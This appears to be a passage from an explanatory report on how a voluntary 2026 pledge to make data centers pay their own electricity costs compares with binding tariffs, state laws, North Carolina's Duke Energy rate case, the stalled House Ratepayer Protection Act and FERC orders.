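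The White House can do little on its own except criticize a company or take its name off the list. It has more power over the Tennessee Valley Authority, because the president appoints the board that sets the authority's rates. Most of the other signatories answer to a state commission, a city or their own members.

### What would give the promise force?

| Where the promise appears | Who can enforce it | What happens if someone breaks it | Main weakness |
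|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Nobody | Bad publicity | Vague terms |
| A tariff | The state commission, or a cooperative's board | The data center still owes the approved charges | The charges may be too low |
| A contract | The utility, in court | The utility can collect an exit fee or draw on collateral | The utility may choose to settle for less |
| A commission order | The commission and the courts | Shareholders may have to absorb costs | A later commission can change it |
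| A state law | The commission and the courts | Courts can overturn rates that violate it | Regulators still have to work out what a data center costs |

In the earlier example, a data center used only 40% of the capacity it ordered, leaving the utility $3 million short each month. With an 85% minimum charge, the utility can bill for most of that shortfall and draw on the data center's collateral if it doesn't pay. Without a minimum charge, the pledge gives the utility no way to collect the money.

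The commission could then refuse to let the utility recover the shortfall from other customers, a decision regulators call a disallowance. In this example shareholders would lose $36 million a year, which would give the utility a strong reason to write better contracts. But a commission usually has to find that the utility acted unreasonably before it can disallow costs, and a utility that followed an approved tariff has a good defense.

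Michigan's commission avoided that problem with DTE's Oracle contracts by deciding in advance that DTE would absorb the loss if the projected savings didn't appear. Such a condition is probably the closest thing to an enforceable version of the pledge.

Disallowances don't work for cooperatives, which have no outside shareholders to take the loss. Members can vote out the board but would still have to pay for the power plant.

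### How is Florida's law different?

In May 2026, two months before the utilities joined the pledge, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that he said would prevent utilities from passing data center costs on to residential and small-business customers, according to Boak and Daly.

A utility covered by the law can't withdraw from it and has to obey it whether or not the utility signed the pledge. NextEra, Duke and TECO, the parent companies of three large investor-owned utilities in Florida, signed the pledge. Although DeSantis did not sign the pledge, it adds little for their Florida customers beyond what the law already requires.

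Under the law, Florida's regulator still decides how much of a shared power line or plant a data center should pay for, and if it sets that share too low, other customers would pay the difference. DeSantis's description also omits larger businesses, so a hospital or a factory might get less protection than a household, though the pledge isn't clear about them either.

Other states have acted as well as Florida. Boak and Daly reported that dozens of legislatures and utility commissions had already moved to make data centers pay for their electricity, including new plants and transmission upgrades.

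### Does a signature help in a rate case?

The pledge may help a consumer advocate a little. The advocate could show it to a utility's witness and ask whether the proposed rates make data centers pay their full cost. If the witness says they do, the advocate can ask for the calculation. If the witness says they don't, the utility has to explain why it signed.

On the day Duke joined, North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, called on it to make the same promise in writing to the state's utilities commission. "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," he said. McLaughlin reported that Jackson thought the signature gave regulators a commitment they could press Duke to formalize.

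But a commission has to decide a rate case on evidence about costs, and a utility's signature on the pledge isn't such evidence. Duke could sign in good faith and still disagree with Jackson about the cost of serving a data center. The pledge also can't give regulators new powers. PJM cited it when filing a plan with FERC in August, but FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority.

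A utility could even cite the pledge to oppose a binding rule, arguing that it had already promised to protect customers. The commission would then have to decide whether the pledge was good enough, even though it contains no numbers.

A separate rate class for data centers would make the promise much easier to check. In a rate case, a utility normally files a study comparing what each class pays with what it costs to serve. If data centers cost $200 million a year to serve and paid $150 million, the study would show the shortfall if they had their own class. A class shared with factories and hospitals can hide it, because the study combines data centers' costs and payments with those of the other customers.

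### What happened in North Carolina?

North Carolina is the clearest case since July of officials using a utility's signature to demand binding terms.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Week of 20 July 2026 | Duke Energy Carolinas agrees to join a fast-track process for data center rates, as part of a proposed rate-case settlement |
| 23 July | Duke signs the pledge, and the governor and attorney general call for a binding tariff |
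| Mid-September | Jackson asks the commission to create a separate rate class |
| Early October | Duke and data center operators agree on a tariff |
| 16 November | The commission approves rate increases and revised terms for large data centers |
| 1 January 2027 | Duke's new rates are due to take effect |

Jackson made his September filing in a process that the commission had started at his request. He wanted one set of rules for all data centers, known to Duke's customers in advance, and protection for households from the costs and risks. He also said Duke was adding data centers "without a clear plan on how to protect ratepayers" (Eastwood, 2026, *Proposal Offered To Ensure Data Centers Pay Their Fair Share*). Duke had announced its Customer Protection Plus framework seven weeks earlier, so he evidently didn't think it was enough.

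The October agreement changed Jackson's tone, and he saw it as major progress (Turner, 2026, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff 'massive step'*). But environmental groups said it fell short on some key points (Turner, 2026, *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff*). Turner described the rate as helping to ensure that large users pay for "many of the costs" of serving them. "Many" is less than the full cost that data center companies promised to pay, though the wording could just be a reporter's caution.

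In November, the commission approved the data center rates along with Duke's rate increases, according to Turner's *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (2026). It also ordered new fees for data centers and refunds for customers, according to Focal News' *Duke Energy Rate Hike Approved by NC Utilities Commission* (2026).

The pledge probably deserves only a small part of the credit. Duke had agreed to the fast-track process days before signing, and the commission could have approved a tariff without the pledge. Signing may have made it more awkward for Duke to insist on weak terms, since officials could quote its promise back to it.

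Household bills are still going up. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) put the average increase at 3.7% a year for Duke Energy Carolinas and 3.4% for Duke Energy Progress, the company's other utility in the state. Duke expects the increases to raise its revenue by $496 million and $338 million, respectively.

Focal News gave a higher figure for residential customers, 4.7% a year, and estimated that monthly bills would rise by $6 to $10. That compounds to about 9.6% over two years, almost the same as the 9.5% Jackson's office calculated for the July settlement. Jackson had refused to join that settlement because he thought the increase was too high, although Duke had originally asked for 18%.

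None of this shows that Duke broke the pledge, because the increases cover much more than data centers. But many customers will get the new protections and a higher bill at the same time.

That month the commission also approved a long-term plan that delays the closing of coal plants and adds gas generation, a decision that could matter as much as the tariff. Eastwood notes that the plan determines what Duke can build to meet the demand it forecasts. It therefore affects the total cost of new plants, which the tariff helps divide among Duke's customers. If Duke builds plants for data centers that never come, even a good tariff may not cover the full cost.

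### What about the other signatories?

Elsewhere, too, state commissions have brought about the most concrete changes since July. Michigan's commission approved DTE's contracts with Google in October, and Entergy negotiated Meta's extra payments while it needed approval from Louisiana's commission.

Pennsylvania's commission may go further. In September it decided to consider ratemaking for data centers, utilities' return on equity, and cutting power to large users when supplies run short (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*). Return on equity is the profit rate that regulators allow shareholders to earn on their investment. A lower rate would weaken a utility's incentive to build more than its customers need. PPL and Exelon signed the pledge and own utilities in Pennsylvania, so they could face new binding rules in a state whose governor didn't sign.

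### What would the House bill do?

H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would make part of the pledge a federal standard that state regulators would have to consider. The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which already lists standards for states to consider. Congress last added to that list in 2021, with standards on electric vehicle charging and on cutting demand at peak times.

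The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the text prepared for the committee vote in July, has two main parts:

- **Rates.** A large data center's rates would have to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local grid upgrade needed to serve it, even if it canceled its contract or stopped buying power.
- **Financial security.** Before building any of that, the utility would have to get money or a financial guarantee from the data center to cover the cost.

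This is more precise than the pledge. "Incremental" means the extra cost a data center causes, so the data center in the earlier hypothetical would owe close to $200 million a year, rather than the $240 million that includes a share of the existing system's cost. Data centers would also have to provide security, which the pledge doesn't mention.

The standard is narrower in other ways. It would apply only to data centers that have a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at a single site or campus and that requested service or signed a contract after the bill became law. An earlier version could have covered other large businesses, as BTW Media reported, but the committee limited it to data centers. The standard also wouldn't cover the higher capacity prices in PJM, because it applies only to upgrades.

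### Why is considering not the same as adopting?

If the bill became law, a state commission would go through these steps:

1. Within a year, it would start considering the standard or set a date for a hearing.
2. It would hold the hearing and take evidence from utilities, data center companies and consumer advocates.
3. Within two years of the bill becoming law, it would decide in writing whether the standard was appropriate. It could decline to adopt it.

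Cooperatives and public power utilities that set their own rates would have to do the same for themselves. Very small ones would be exempt because this part of the 1978 law covers only utilities with retail sales above 500 million kilowatt-hours a year. Butler Public Power District in Nebraska, for example, sells less than half that amount.

A state could also skip the process if it had already adopted a comparable standard, if its commission had held a proceeding on one, or if its legislature had voted on one. The text doesn't require that vote to have succeeded, so a state whose legislature had rejected one could also be exempt.

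Even so, a hearing has some value because it would make a commission that has avoided the subject take evidence on it in public. Consumer advocates could also ask the state's signatories whether they supported the standard, and any that didn't would have some trouble explaining why after signing the pledge.

The process would be slow, though. If the bill became law in December 2026, commissions would have until December 2028 to decide. North Carolina's commission approved its data center terms less than four months after Duke signed the pledge.

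### Where does the bill stand?

The committee approved the bill 52–0 on 21 July, two days before the utilities joined the pledge. The full House passed it 417–3 on 16 September under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

The next day, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator block a bill. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because states would be free to reject the standard. He offered his own bill, which would force large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need, but Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, blocked it. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) quotes Heinrich as wanting "real legislation, with real teeth"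 in place of voluntary pledges.

On 30 September a Senate motion to take up the House bill failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. All the Republicans and four Democrats voted in favor. The majority leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win in an election year, while the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Democrats preferred their own GRID Savings Act, which would make large data centers pay the full cost of upgrades built for them (KSL, *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*).

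Both leaders had a point. The bill had near-unanimous support in the House, and blocking it left voters without even a required hearing. But Schumer was right that a state could comply with the bill and still let households pay.

The bill was still not law on 10 October (Jones, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*). It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

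The House bill's failure may matter less than the argument over it suggests. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift states were already making through large-load tariffs. Its failure probably matters most in states that haven't begun that shift.

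### What did FERC order in June?

FERC can issue binding orders, but its authority covers only part of a customer's bill. In June 2026 it sent regional grid operators "show cause" orders about how they connect data centers and other large users. Such an order generally requires a company to justify its existing rules or propose better ones.

Latitude Media reported that the operators' revised rules are supposed to include "cost recovery agreements", so that data center projects pay for the infrastructure built to support them. If a transmission company spent $100 million on a line for a data center and the developer then canceled, the developer would still owe the money under a good agreement. Without one, the company would probably try to recover it from everyone who uses the regional grid.

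FERC left it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers. So even if a data center pays for its high-voltage line, the state commission decides who pays for local wires and, in many states, the utility's power plants. If the commission sets the data center's rate for these too low, FERC can't correct it.

The orders also don't seem to reach Georgia Power or Duke's utilities in the Carolinas, because much of the Southeast has no regional grid operator. Customers there depend almost entirely on their state commissions.

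Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, said in July that "real teeth could come from FERC or Congress". Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins was more skeptical about Congress and expected any solution to come from "bold state leaders", although he thought FERC and PJM also needed to act. Events since then mostly support Silverman's view. The Senate blocked the House bill, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, and North Carolina approved a tariff.

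### Do the signatories mean it?

The sharpest criticism concerns companies that signed the pledge and then resisted binding rules. Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network called it "disappointing, but perhaps not surprising" that technology companies were doing this in California. Opposing one bill doesn't prove bad faith, but *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the industry also objected to late changes in the House bill. It did so even though no state would have had to adopt that bill's standard. The companies would be easier to believe if they named a binding rule they would accept.

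Utilities have better reasons to want a tariff. It protects them when a project fails, and similar terms across states would make it harder for a developer to play one utility against another. Duke's agreement in October suggests it was willing to accept enforceable terms, at least once its regulator had opened a proceeding. In July its spokesman, Jeff Brooks, said that "we must put customers first" and that the company's agreements with data centers were designed to do that.

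How much a utility wants to build raises a harder question about its sincerity. Consumer advocates told McLaughlin that households could pay for plants based on overly optimistic forecasts. Duke says, plausibly, that its growth also comes from factories and a rising population, and it expects data centers to save existing customers billions of dollars in the long term. A utility can believe all of that and still overbuild, because its shareholders earn a return on the plants whether or not it signs the pledge.

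Husted gave the Senate a practical reason for supporters of data centers to take the promise seriously. If people believe every new data center will raise their bills, he said, opposition will grow and construction will slow. By that logic, a signatory that wants to keep building needs protections its customers can see, and a tariff with published terms is more likely to persuade them than a signature on the pledge.
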